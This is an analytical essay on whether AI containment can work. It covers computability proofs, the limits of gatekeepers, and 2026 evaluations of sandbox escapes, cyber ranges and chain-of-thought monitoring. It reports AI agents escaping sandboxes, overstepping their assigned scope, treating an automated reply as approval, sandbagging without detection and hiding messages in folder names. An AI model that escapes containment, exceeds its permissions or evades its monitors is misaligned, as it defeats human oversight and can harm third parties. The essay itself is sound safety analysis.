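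Control needs Harm's answer, so they conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

Steps 1 to 4 are sound. But "containable" here means allowing every harmless run, so a gatekeeper that blocks every harmful run and a few harmless ones does not meet the definition, and neither does a box that blocks everything. The proof doesn't show that either would let anything harmful out, so it does not refute Lampson's version of the problem.

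Control must also give its answer before the run begins. An operator could instead let HaltHarm run and stop it as soon as it tries to start HarmHumans, which would contain it whether or not T ever halts. Real harm does not come in one labelled routine, so an operator might not recognize it in time. But that difficulty is separate from the halting problem, so a proof about halting cannot show that it is insoluble.

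The proofs also show only that no checker can be right about every program, while the people guarding a particular AI need to be right only about that AI. Alfonseca and colleagues try to extend the result to a particular AI by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language includes HarmHumans. These assumptions aren't quite enough, because a machine could be able to simulate every program and still never call HarmHumans itself, which would make it harmless on every input. Their conclusion does hold for a machine that carries out whatever program its input describes, including any harmful steps. A coding agent with unlimited permissions comes fairly close to that.

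### What a gatekeeper can and cannot certify

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a more familiar setting, in which an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform some forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens, and the number of steps is the evidence. But for some safe programs, no evidence will ever confirm that they comply. His example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither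 proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists. They know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every test that anyone could run would find the program harmless. Yet to certify the program as safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

For two other rules, the gatekeeper can in general confirm neither violations nor compliance. The first is confidentiality, which requires the program to publish the same output whichever of two secret memos it receives. If one run has published a line that the other hasn't, the slower run may still publish it, so the difference doesn't prove a leak. The second rule is that every request must eventually get an answer. The gatekeeper can't conclude from a long wait that the answer will never come, or from one answer that the next request will get one.

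Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct, for any given gatekeeper, a safe program that the gatekeeper will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A gatekeeper that makes no mistakes can never issue that certificate, so the program searches forever without opening the safe and is therefore safe. The program only needs to be slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates.

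The gatekeeper's task becomes possible if programs may run for at most an hour, because it can run each one in isolation for that hour and see whether it opens the safe. It cannot always reach a verdict faster. Someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, much as Contrary does to Halts. If the gatekeeper reaches its verdict on this program well before the hour is up, the program has time to prove it wrong, so a gatekeeper that is never wrong must sometimes run for nearly the whole hour.

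For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers is only limited reassurance. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, so if it runs long enough without stopping, it must repeat itself, and in principle someone could check everything it will ever do. But the number of states quickly becomes too large to check in practice. Even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

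### Hard cases and ordinary ones

These are worst-case results, and worst cases may be rare. To show how hard small programs can be to analyze, Alfonseca and colleagues point to busy beavers, tiny machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. One with five working states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote their paper, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines ever stop. Mathematicians study busy beavers because they are extreme, so we can infer little about typical programs from them.

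Pérez-Acle tested typical ones, or at least random ones. He generated 2.2 million programs of between 4 and 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for only 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs of the greatest length. With 32 steps it missed 0.2% of them, and with 128 steps or more it missed no unsafe program of any length. (For confidentiality, longer tests did not remove every error, because some harmless programs publish the same endless sequence at two different speeds.)

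Programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper gave the opposite result. Pérez-Acle built eight gatekeepers and, for each one, a program that does the opposite of its verdict. He repeated this with eight time limits. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole limit was ever right about its own opponent, and it was right every time.

The result about opponents probably matters more for AI agents than the result about random programs, because agents do not write random instructions. Those that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to work out how to fool a scorer. But the programs in the proof contain the gatekeeper's entire code or have some way of running it, and a developer can try to deny an agent both. Neither experiment measures how often an agent would write a program that a good gatekeeper misjudges. Pérez-Acle says that he does not claim that deployed agents fail,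 and that his theorems give no probability of harm.

He also proves that a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. It needs a machine-checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit other harmless programs. For example, if a company needs its agent to run only certain kinds of report, and a checker can recognize those reports from their text, the gatekeeper can do its job without error. No such list exists if the company insists on admitting every safe program.

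### Systems that rewrite themselves

If an AI changes its own code, a safety certificate for one version may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as an update rule that takes one program and returns the next. He proves that, for certain update rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, not to safety itself. He concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever", where narrow AI means a system whose behavior has stopped changing.

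One of the theorem's odd assumptions is that a program that never does anything counts as unsafe. That suits a property like always giving an answer, but for containment, a program that does nothing is as safe as possible. This problem can be fixed, since the proof would also work for a containment property if the update rule preserved one program's status and changed another's.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it does not apply to update rules that always preserve safety. For example, a system might be allowed to rewrite anything except the filter on its network connection, which runs on a separate machine. The system could keep changing indefinitely, and a guarantee about what passes the filter would hold for as long as the filter did. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if designers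 allow only a small, fixed set of changes, which would limit self-improvement. His conclusion about narrow AI follows only because he defines a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction.

The theorem also does not imply his conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. In the example he gives to show that his assumptions can hold, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update makes any program answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm can correctly answer "no" for any program known to be safe without examining it. Which programs keep their status is still undecidable, but only because no algorithm can tell in general which ones were safe to begin with. His claim may be true of other update rules, but it would need a separate proof.

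Another of his theorems shows that if a verifier looks only at how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs, someone can construct a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on the rest, at every stage of its development. This is correct, and it is a good reason not to treat a passed evaluation as a guarantee. But Gumbau Mezquita also argues that every verifier that finishes must be limited in this way, which overlooks verifiers that read code. If a short program contains no instruction to open a network connection and no way to add one, a checker can establish in a few seconds that the program will never open one, whatever its input.

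He also argues against having one general AI supervise another. A supervisor strong enough to understand the first system would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The argument relies on the claim that a weaker supervisor must have a blind spot. That is true of a supervisor that only samples behavior, but not of a simple program that checks proofs, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it.

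### Yampolskiy's broader case

Yampolskiy does not rest his argument on computability alone. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
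- Under delegated control, the car waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has concluded that exercise would do him good.

Each kind of control gives the machine more of the decision than the one before. Yampolskiy argues that people can have control or safety but never both in full, since people can give foolish or malicious orders and a machine that overrules those orders is no longer under control.

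He offers a short proof that explicit control cannot be complete. Suppose an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. The proof shows that no machine can follow every order, because some orders contradict themselves, but there seems little reason to worry about this. A car that cannot interpret "Disobey!" is no more dangerous than one that can, and a sandbox with no network connection works the same way whatever anyone says to the AI inside it.

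He also collects impossibility results from other fields, including voting theory and the ethics of population size. Many of these concern the difficulty of deciding what people want or ought to want. That difficulty matters for giving an AI good goals, but people can limit what a system can access without agreeing on a theory of ethics.

Rice's theorem rules out testing arbitrary programs, but Yampolskiy concedes that, in theory, developers do not face an arbitrary program, because they can design a particular AI to have the safety properties they want. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues has the same limitation, since it also concerns a checker for every possible program.

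He doubts that it will help in practice. A leading machine learning conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, so he estimates that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. Even if they are ten times as productive as the others, he gives them only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves about a 91% chance that the world will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

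This is a rough forecast about people's priorities. It assumes that conference attendance predicts who will build general AI, and that researchers outside the safety workshop will give safety no serious thought. It also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem. An AI built by careless people is still one particular system, which somebody else can examine or put behind a barrier. Yampolskiy makes a stronger argument when he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence they had to treat as a black box. Russell's view is a reason to build systems people understand, and it does not depend on a theorem.

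### Ways around the theorems

Programmers have dealt with undecidability for decades, and they get useful guarantees by settling for slightly weaker ones than the theorems rule out. Pérez-Acle lists several methods already in use, each of which involves a trade-off.

| Method | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Run only programs that a checker can prove safe | The eBPF verifier, which screens programs that extend an operating system's core | Safe programs that the checker cannot prove safe |
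| Require a proof with every program | Proof-carrying code | Safe programs that arrive without a proof |
| Limit how much a program may compute | The "gas" budget for transactions on the Ethereum blockchain | Programs that need more computation |
| Stop a forbidden operation when it occurs | Runtime monitors | A verdict before the program starts |

How many safe programs a checker wrongly rejects depends on how good the checker is. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, on every simple model of a certain size. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, which suggests it would do poorly on more complicated programs. More sophisticated methods did much better on real but very short programs. Of 483,641 programs with up to four instructions, they correctly classified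 98.2% as safe or unsafe and left the rest undecided.

Another approach is to limit what programs can do instead of judging the programs themselves. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes that an AI's code should have no direct means of affecting the world. It can only submit requests, such as "send this email", and a separate gate checks whether the sender has permission. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the gate only has to read a piece of text in a fixed format, not predict what a program will do. McCann has a commercial interest in the idea because he works for Mashin, a software vendor, but the reasoning is sound, and operating systems and databases have long worked this way.

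In his example of what goes wrong without such a gate, an agent has three tools, for email, database queries and web browsing. A filter checks outgoing email for sensitive data, but nothing checks the browser. The agent looks up sensitive data, puts it into a web address and opens the address in the browser. If every action had to pass through one gate, the browser request would at least have been checked.

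But an action can pass a check and still do harm. McCann acknowledges that his approach will enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one. For example, a gate that checked only whether OpenAI's agents were allowed to use the package service would have let through the messages they left in folder names. Someone still has to work out what the permitted actions can achieve in combination. That can be very difficult, though studying a short list of permitted actions is easier than studying every program an AI might write. The gate also has to work as designed, and the flaws in Artifactory show what can happen when it does not.

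### Does a guarantee cost too much?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that people should simply restrict the programs. They reply that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software behaves as intended, is possible only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence will need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to solve the problems people want it for, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They conclude that a superintelligence restricted enough to verify would not be worth building.

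This is a good argument against restricting what a system can compute, but a weaker one against restricting what it can do. In a design like the one McCann describes, an AI can use any program to think about an epidemic, but its only outlet is a report that people read. A guarantee about the outlet doesn't require anyone to verify the thinking.

Any outlet that makes a contained AI system useful is also a risk. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a perfectly leakproof system is either impossible or pointless, because nobody benefits from a system that lets nothing out, and any useful output affects the world. The "pointless" half is hard to dispute, and people who run an oracle face the same problem. But Chalmers's argument concerns perfect isolation and doesn't show that every outlet is equally dangerous. A system that may answer only yes or no can do less harm than one that may write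 code for people to run, but it is also less useful. Developers have to choose how much to restrict a system, and none of the theorems establishes how much usefulness they must give up for a given reduction in risk.

They may also settle for less than a guarantee. McCann's reason to be wary of this is that small gaps add up over many actions, just as low failure rates do over many runs. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and each action is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes the monitor is 63%.

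People already accept software without guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They write that people are confident, for practical purposes, that the app is not one of the troublesome cases. They think it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, particularly one that learns and adapts, but they also say that computability theory cannot answer that question.

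## Does containment fall behind as models become more capable?

Computability theory sets the same limits for every generation of models, so we can't use them to determine whether containment is catching up with models or falling behind. The pace claim is that containment will fall behind no matter what feasible effort people put into it. Testing that claim requires a common scale for the strength of barriers and the capability of models.

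### A version that can be tested

Let C stand for a model's capability, meaning how strong a barrier it can get past, and D for the strength of the barrier around it, on the same scale. A simple assumption is that the probability of a failure in any one run depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(D − C))

Chess ratings turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning with the same kind of curve. If C and D are equal, the barrier fails in half of all runs. If the barrier is 4 points ahead, it fails in 1.8% of them. Three possible futures that start from that lead look like this:

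| Year | C and D both gain 1 a year | C gains 2, D gains 1 | C gains 1, D gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 26.9% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 50% | 0.03% |

If containment and capability improve at the same rate, the failure rate per run stays constant, however capable the models become. If capability grows twice as fast, containment that starts well ahead fails in about half of runs within four years. A rising count of incidents is not enough to show that containment is falling behind, because developers may only be running more agents.

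Testing new models against an old barrier isn't enough either, because evidence about pace has to include changes in D. Suppose C and D both gain a point a year. The year-4 model gets past the year-4 barrier in 1.8% of runs, but it would get past the year-0 barrier in 50%. A test that never changes will make containment look as if it is failing even when it is keeping up.

People who say that containment will fall behind "in principle" also claim that no feasible effort could close the gap. Developers can make D grow faster by spending more money and accepting slower research and less useful models, but on this view C would outgrow D even at the greatest effort anyone could sustain. The claim would be refuted if, at some feasible level of effort, failures held steady from one generation of models to the next.

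C depends on both a model's ability and its inclination to break out, because a barrier fails only if a model tries to get past it and succeeds. If a new model is better at breaking out but less likely to try, the failure rate could rise or fall.

### The same test with newer models

OpenAI's long-horizon model took an hour to find a way out of a sandbox in which earlier models had given up. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to persistence. Because the sandbox was the same, this is the most direct comparison on record, but it covers only one task, and OpenAI does not say how many runs it did.

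Persistence depends partly on how long a developer lets a model work. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to be moving. Some of the apparent growth in C between two models may therefore come from testers allowing the later model more computing.

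AISI has also tested how often models attack targets outside their assigned task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target will later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI ran fewer tests of GPT-5.5. On the formula's scale, the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% is a gain of about 1.8 points for the model.

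But AISI had switched off OpenAI's misuse filters, and the tools and the internet in the test were simulated, so no working barrier kept the model from its targets. The test measures how often a model oversteps its instructions when nothing stops it, so it mostly tests inclination. When AISI told Astra that anything not on a list was out of scope, the rate of overstepping fell substantially, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, but Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack. AISI thinks the main weakness of its results is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

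In OpenAI's own test, the same two models rank in the opposite order. *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua, describes results from the evaluation OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. Astra never went beyond its permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. The article doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without safeguards. OpenAI also knew about this failure before it released Astra and may have trained the model to avoid it, so the result could reflect a fix for this one failure. Even so, anyone who cites one of these tests as evidence of the trend should explain why they discount the other.

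A third series shows hardly any trend. AISI counted how often models cheated in its cyber evaluations by using shortcuts or forbidden actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for three successive OpenAI models. The first figure comes from 475 runs, so chance alone could have moved it about three percentage points either way.

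Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, however, is rising steeply. AISI measures it with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into through a long sequence of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that it was only the second model to do so.

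AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results AISI published in December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, at a median of $168 per run compared with $429.

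Zero Energy comes closest to measuring whether models are outpacing containment, because the defences improved between the two ranges and the models still overcame them. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations: the range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI responding to the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models start closer to their target than intended.

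Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more mixed picture. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. Its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, though Irregular and AISI evidently mean different things by "hardened". If evasion has stalled, a monitored sandbox may be holding up better than an unmonitored one, the opposite of what Zero Energy alone would suggest.

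None of these tests measures containment as a whole. A range tests whether a model can break into someone else's network. The simulated supply-chain test and the counts of cheating measure whether it respects limits. Only OpenAI's sandbox case involved a model escaping the environment it was running in, and that case doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed and stopped it in time.

### Where defence has gained

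Researchers can test whether D is rising by keeping the attackers' skill roughly constant and changing the safeguards. AISI has done this for misuse safeguards, with its own experts as attackers. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time these experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable.

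According to the same announcement, the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a 40-fold increase would take three and a half years. But there is no known way to convert between hours of expert effort against a filter and the length of tasks a model can do, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether safeguards are ahead. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes hours of human effort a less reliable measure of protection. In May it reported that task lengths were doubling faster than before.

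A new model does not always improve on the last. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports regressions that OpenAI had to offset by making the model refuse more high-risk requests.

OpenAI has one result where the model stayed the same and the safeguards changed. When the model ran with the instructions and software of a production product, attacks on outside systems fell, possibly by more than a hundredfold. On the formula's scale, a hundredfold drop adds at least 4.6 points to the defence, more than twice what Astra gained on GPT-5.6 Sol in the supply-chain test. Subtracting one number from the other would mean little, since they come from different tests and OpenAI's is a preliminary best case.

 

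Production instructions also work by steering the model, so the drop shows that a safeguard improved, but not that any sandbox did. The same is true of a change OpenAI made to its long-horizon model. The company had noticed that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and training them to do so kept the model within bounds for longer.

Defenders can also use AI, in which case D rises along with C. Suppose D = D₀ + *k*C, where *k* is the number of points defenders add to the barrier for each new point of capability. The barrier's lead is then D₀ − (1 − *k*)C. If *k* is 1, the lead never changes. If it is one half, the lead shrinks by one point for every two points of new capability, and above 1 the lead grows. Nobody has measured *k*, but it is probably not zero. Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July break-in, as IST points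 out, and AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their research platform.

Defenders may also have a head start against outside attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites AISI's finding that open-weight models lag the most capable models by four to six months, which gives a company with access to the newest models some time to find flaws in its own systems. A developer trying to contain its newest model lacks this advantage because it has no stronger model to use as a guard.

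In some fields defence gains much faster than attack. Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so ten extra bits multiply the attacker's work by 1,024, but they add almost no work for the defender. The man who broke into 14 companies with Claude and Codex still could not open an encrypted file that protected about $4 million. So there is no general law that attackers outpace defenders. But encryption's advantage comes from its mathematical structure, and a sandbox, which is a large piece of ordinary software, has no comparable advantage. Attackers usually get around encryption by stealing a key, and OpenAI's agents did much the same when they used credentials that people had left exposed.

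### Could a model talk its way out?

Some barriers depend on a person who can release the system or approve its actions. In 2002, Yudkowsky set out to show that such a person might give in. In his AI-box experiments, he played the AI and talked by text for at least two hours with a volunteer "gatekeeper", who only had to keep refusing to let him out. His first two gatekeepers let him out. By his own later account, he played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

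The documentation is very weak. The players agreed to keep the conversations private, so nobody else can check which arguments worked, or whether a gatekeeper gave in for some reason outside the game, such as wanting people to take the danger seriously. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. At most, the games show that some people gave in after expecting to hold out. They involved no AI, so they are no evidence of how persuasion changes as models improve.

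AISI studied how persuasive real conversational AI is in large-scale experiments published in *Science* in December 2025. Such experiments are a sounder basis than five private games for judging how persuasive models are. But to estimate how often a gatekeeper would give in, researchers would have to test people who had been told to refuse and knew the system was trying to get out.

Human approval has a mixed record as a safeguard. The open-source maintainer whom a Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive rejected its code. In AISI's later simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but the safeguard failed because no person was reviewing the requests. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

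The claim that containment falls behind is perhaps most plausible for human gatekeepers, because models may become more persuasive every year while people stay much the same. But the procedures gatekeepers follow can improve. Yudkowsky's rules required the gatekeeper to keep talking, whereas a company can let its staff end the conversation, require two people to approve a request, or have staff judge written requests without talking to the model.

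### A safeguard that has become weaker

OpenAI reports that one of its safeguards has become less effective. Many of its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". When OpenAI asked Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and the monitors sometimes missed its sabotage.

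Models have quickly become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, an ability OpenAI tested with more than 13,000 tasks. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of about a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions to change it only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and Astra 60.9%. On the formula's scale, each gap between successive models is a little over two points. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, so a monitor could check only the actions.

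This matters because METR's reassurance earlier in the year, that current models would struggle to hide a plan, rested on their need to reason in readable text. That need remains. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra cannot yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems, and OpenAI has found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less inclined to misbehave, with about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may therefore be less likely to misbehave even though it is better able to hide its methods, but the evidence for its better behavior comes partly from monitors that become less reliable as models get better at hiding.

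GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend, evading these monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to its system card. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that this kind of monitoring "has or will soon have little value where it matters", although he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts for now. OpenAI is looking into replacements, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, but has not shown that they make up for the loss.

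OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said when Astra was launched that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". This is weaker than the claim that containment falls behind as models become more capable, though people could easily confuse the two. The methods could still keep up even if nothing guarantees that they will.

### Which parts have data?

The growth in models' capabilities is well documented, at least for cyber skills and control over written reasoning. There is also fair evidence that a fixed barrier becomes less secure as models improve, but tests of whether newer models are more likely to try to get past one have given conflicting results.

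There is much less data on D. AISI's series covers misuse safeguards, and OpenAI's data on declining monitorability cover one kind of monitor. No published series tracks sandbox strength over time. The pace claim is about the gap between C and D, which has been observed only indirectly, in the step from The Last Ones to Zero Energy. A single step on one government's test range is too little to establish a trend. Later comparisons may also be harder to trust, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested.

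The claim that no feasible effort could close the gap is extrapolation. Most of the 2026 failures happened when organizations were doing far less than they feasibly could. AISI had no monitor for the evaluation that went wrong, and OpenAI left a package service in place between its agents and the internet despite knowing that it leaked. After Zero Energy, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organizations to patch faster, cut unnecessary internet access and watch for intruders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that none of this advice was new and that the tools already exist.

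Better data would not be hard to collect. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which it calls the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A laboratory could run each of three generations of models in each of three generations of sandbox and record what each sandbox cost to build and run. Comparing models in the same sandbox would show how fast C is growing, and comparing sandboxes with the same model would show how fast D is growing and at what cost. If the newest model escaped from the newest sandbox no more often than the oldest model escaped from the oldest sandbox, containment would have kept pace at the recorded cost.

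## Can recorded failures show that containment cannot work?

No published study compares several generations of models in several generations of sandboxes, so people who think containment will fall behind mostly argue from incidents. An incident can support their claim, but the support is weaker if the incident would have been likely even if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, quantifies this.

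### Two explanations of the same failure

One explanation of the 2026 failures, called here the carelessness hypothesis, is that containment works when people do it competently, but AI companies and testers have done it badly. The rival explanation, the pace claim, is that containment cannot keep up however well people do it.

Suppose someone who has heard of no incidents gives the pace claim a 30% chance and the carelessness hypothesis the other 70%. Her odds on the pace claim are 30 to 70, or 0.43. When evidence arrives, she multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

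new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the pace claim is true) / P(evidence if carelessness is the problem)

She learns that a sandbox has failed, and that its only exit depended on a single program. Such a sandbox would probably fail eventually under either hypothesis, say with a probability of 96% if the pace claim is true and 80% if carelessness is the problem. The ratio is 1.2, so her odds on the pace claim rise to 0.51, a probability of 34%. The failure may be shocking, but she should have expected it under both hypotheses, so it barely helps her choose between them.

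If the sandbox had several independent barriers that experts had checked beforehand, a failure might be 50% likely under the pace claim and only 10% likely under the carelessness hypothesis. That ratio of 5 would raise her confidence in the pace claim from 30% to 68%. Someone who started at 10% would instead move to 36%, or to 12% on the weaker evidence.

Many weak cases can add up if they are independent. Ten independent failures with a ratio of 1.2 each would take her from 30% to 73%. But many of the 2026 cases are not independent. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces all four of Anthropic's incidents to one partner's tests. Counting them as four failures would raise 30% to 47%, while counting them as one would raise it to 34%. Even 34% is too high, because a barrier that nobody put up would not contain a model under either hypothesis, so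 the ratio is close to 1.

A sandbox failure barely changes the probability that containment is impossible in principle, because sandboxes would sometimes fail whether or not a guarantee is possible. One online essay about a "verification gap" mixes mathematical and engineering support for the impossibility claim. It cites Rice's theorem and other mathematical results, then hidden backdoors in computer chips, poisoned training data and unreliable detectors of deception, and concludes that provable safety is out of reach for general-purpose AI. The engineering faults are dangerous regardless of the theorem, but they add nothing to the mathematics, which would hold even if every chip were flawless. They are relevant to the essay's other conclusion, that people's ability to build AI has outrun their ability to control it, though a list of current faults doesn't show how either ability has changed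 over time.

The essay also claims that an effective check must be as complex as the system it oversees. An unplugged network cable is a counterexample, at least for containment. The essay later recommends layered defences and formally verified components, so its author evidently thinks that people can verify some parts of a system.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

A failure would be strong evidence for the pace claim if it met the conditions below, because each one rules out another explanation for the failure. The table shows how they apply to the Hugging Face attack and to the September training run in which an agent reached a public chatbot.

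| Condition | What it rules out | Hugging Face, July | Training run, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards correctly configured | A missing or badly set barrier | Partly met: the flaws were unknown, but OpenAI staff knew agents were getting out through the service | Not met: the DNS filter had a gap |
| Independent safeguards | Reliance on one weak part | Not met: isolation depended on one service | Partly met: the web proxy held, but nothing behind the DNS filter stopped the messages |
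| All safeguards switched on | A safeguard that never had a chance to work | Not met: misuse filters were off | Partly met: the automatic stop failed |
| Somebody watching who can act | An ignored alarm | Not met: staff let the run continue after an alert | Partly met: the alert was quick, the response slow |
| Failure again after a thorough repair | One unlucky flaw | Partly met: the repair was incomplete | Partly met: new controls, but a different route |
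| More failures with stronger models, at the same effort | A barrier that is imperfect but not falling behind | Not tested | Not tested |

Recurrence is the condition that people cite most readily. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) traces OpenAI's troubles from the spring, when agents probed for a way out, to the September incident. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also notes that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left unpatched an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. This weakens the inference from repeated failure to impossibility, because one would expect a second failure after a hasty repair whether or not containment can work in principle.

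The September incident is better evidence because OpenAI had good reason to be careful by then, and the agent still got out. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) connects the delay with the push by American lawmakers for AI kill switches. A likelihood ratio of 2 for this incident is a defensible guess, but only a guess, and would raise a probability of 30% to 46%.

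The carelessness hypothesis also has a weakness. Almost any breach looks careless afterwards, because investigators can usually name the patch or setting that would have stopped it. If that is enough to count a failure as incompetence, no failure could count against the hypothesis. Developers and their critics could avoid this by agreeing before a test on what competent containment requires, and having an outsider confirm that the sandbox meets the standard. It would then be much harder to blame a failure on carelessness.

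The pace claim should also be refutable. Suppose the rate of escapes from properly isolated sandboxes held steady from one generation of models to the next. If that result is 80% likely under the carelessness hypothesis and 20% likely under the pace claim, it would lower the probability of the pace claim from 30% to about 10%. Evidence that repairs stayed effective when new models arrived, or that careful organizations avoided the failures that careless ones had with the same models, would also count against the pace claim.

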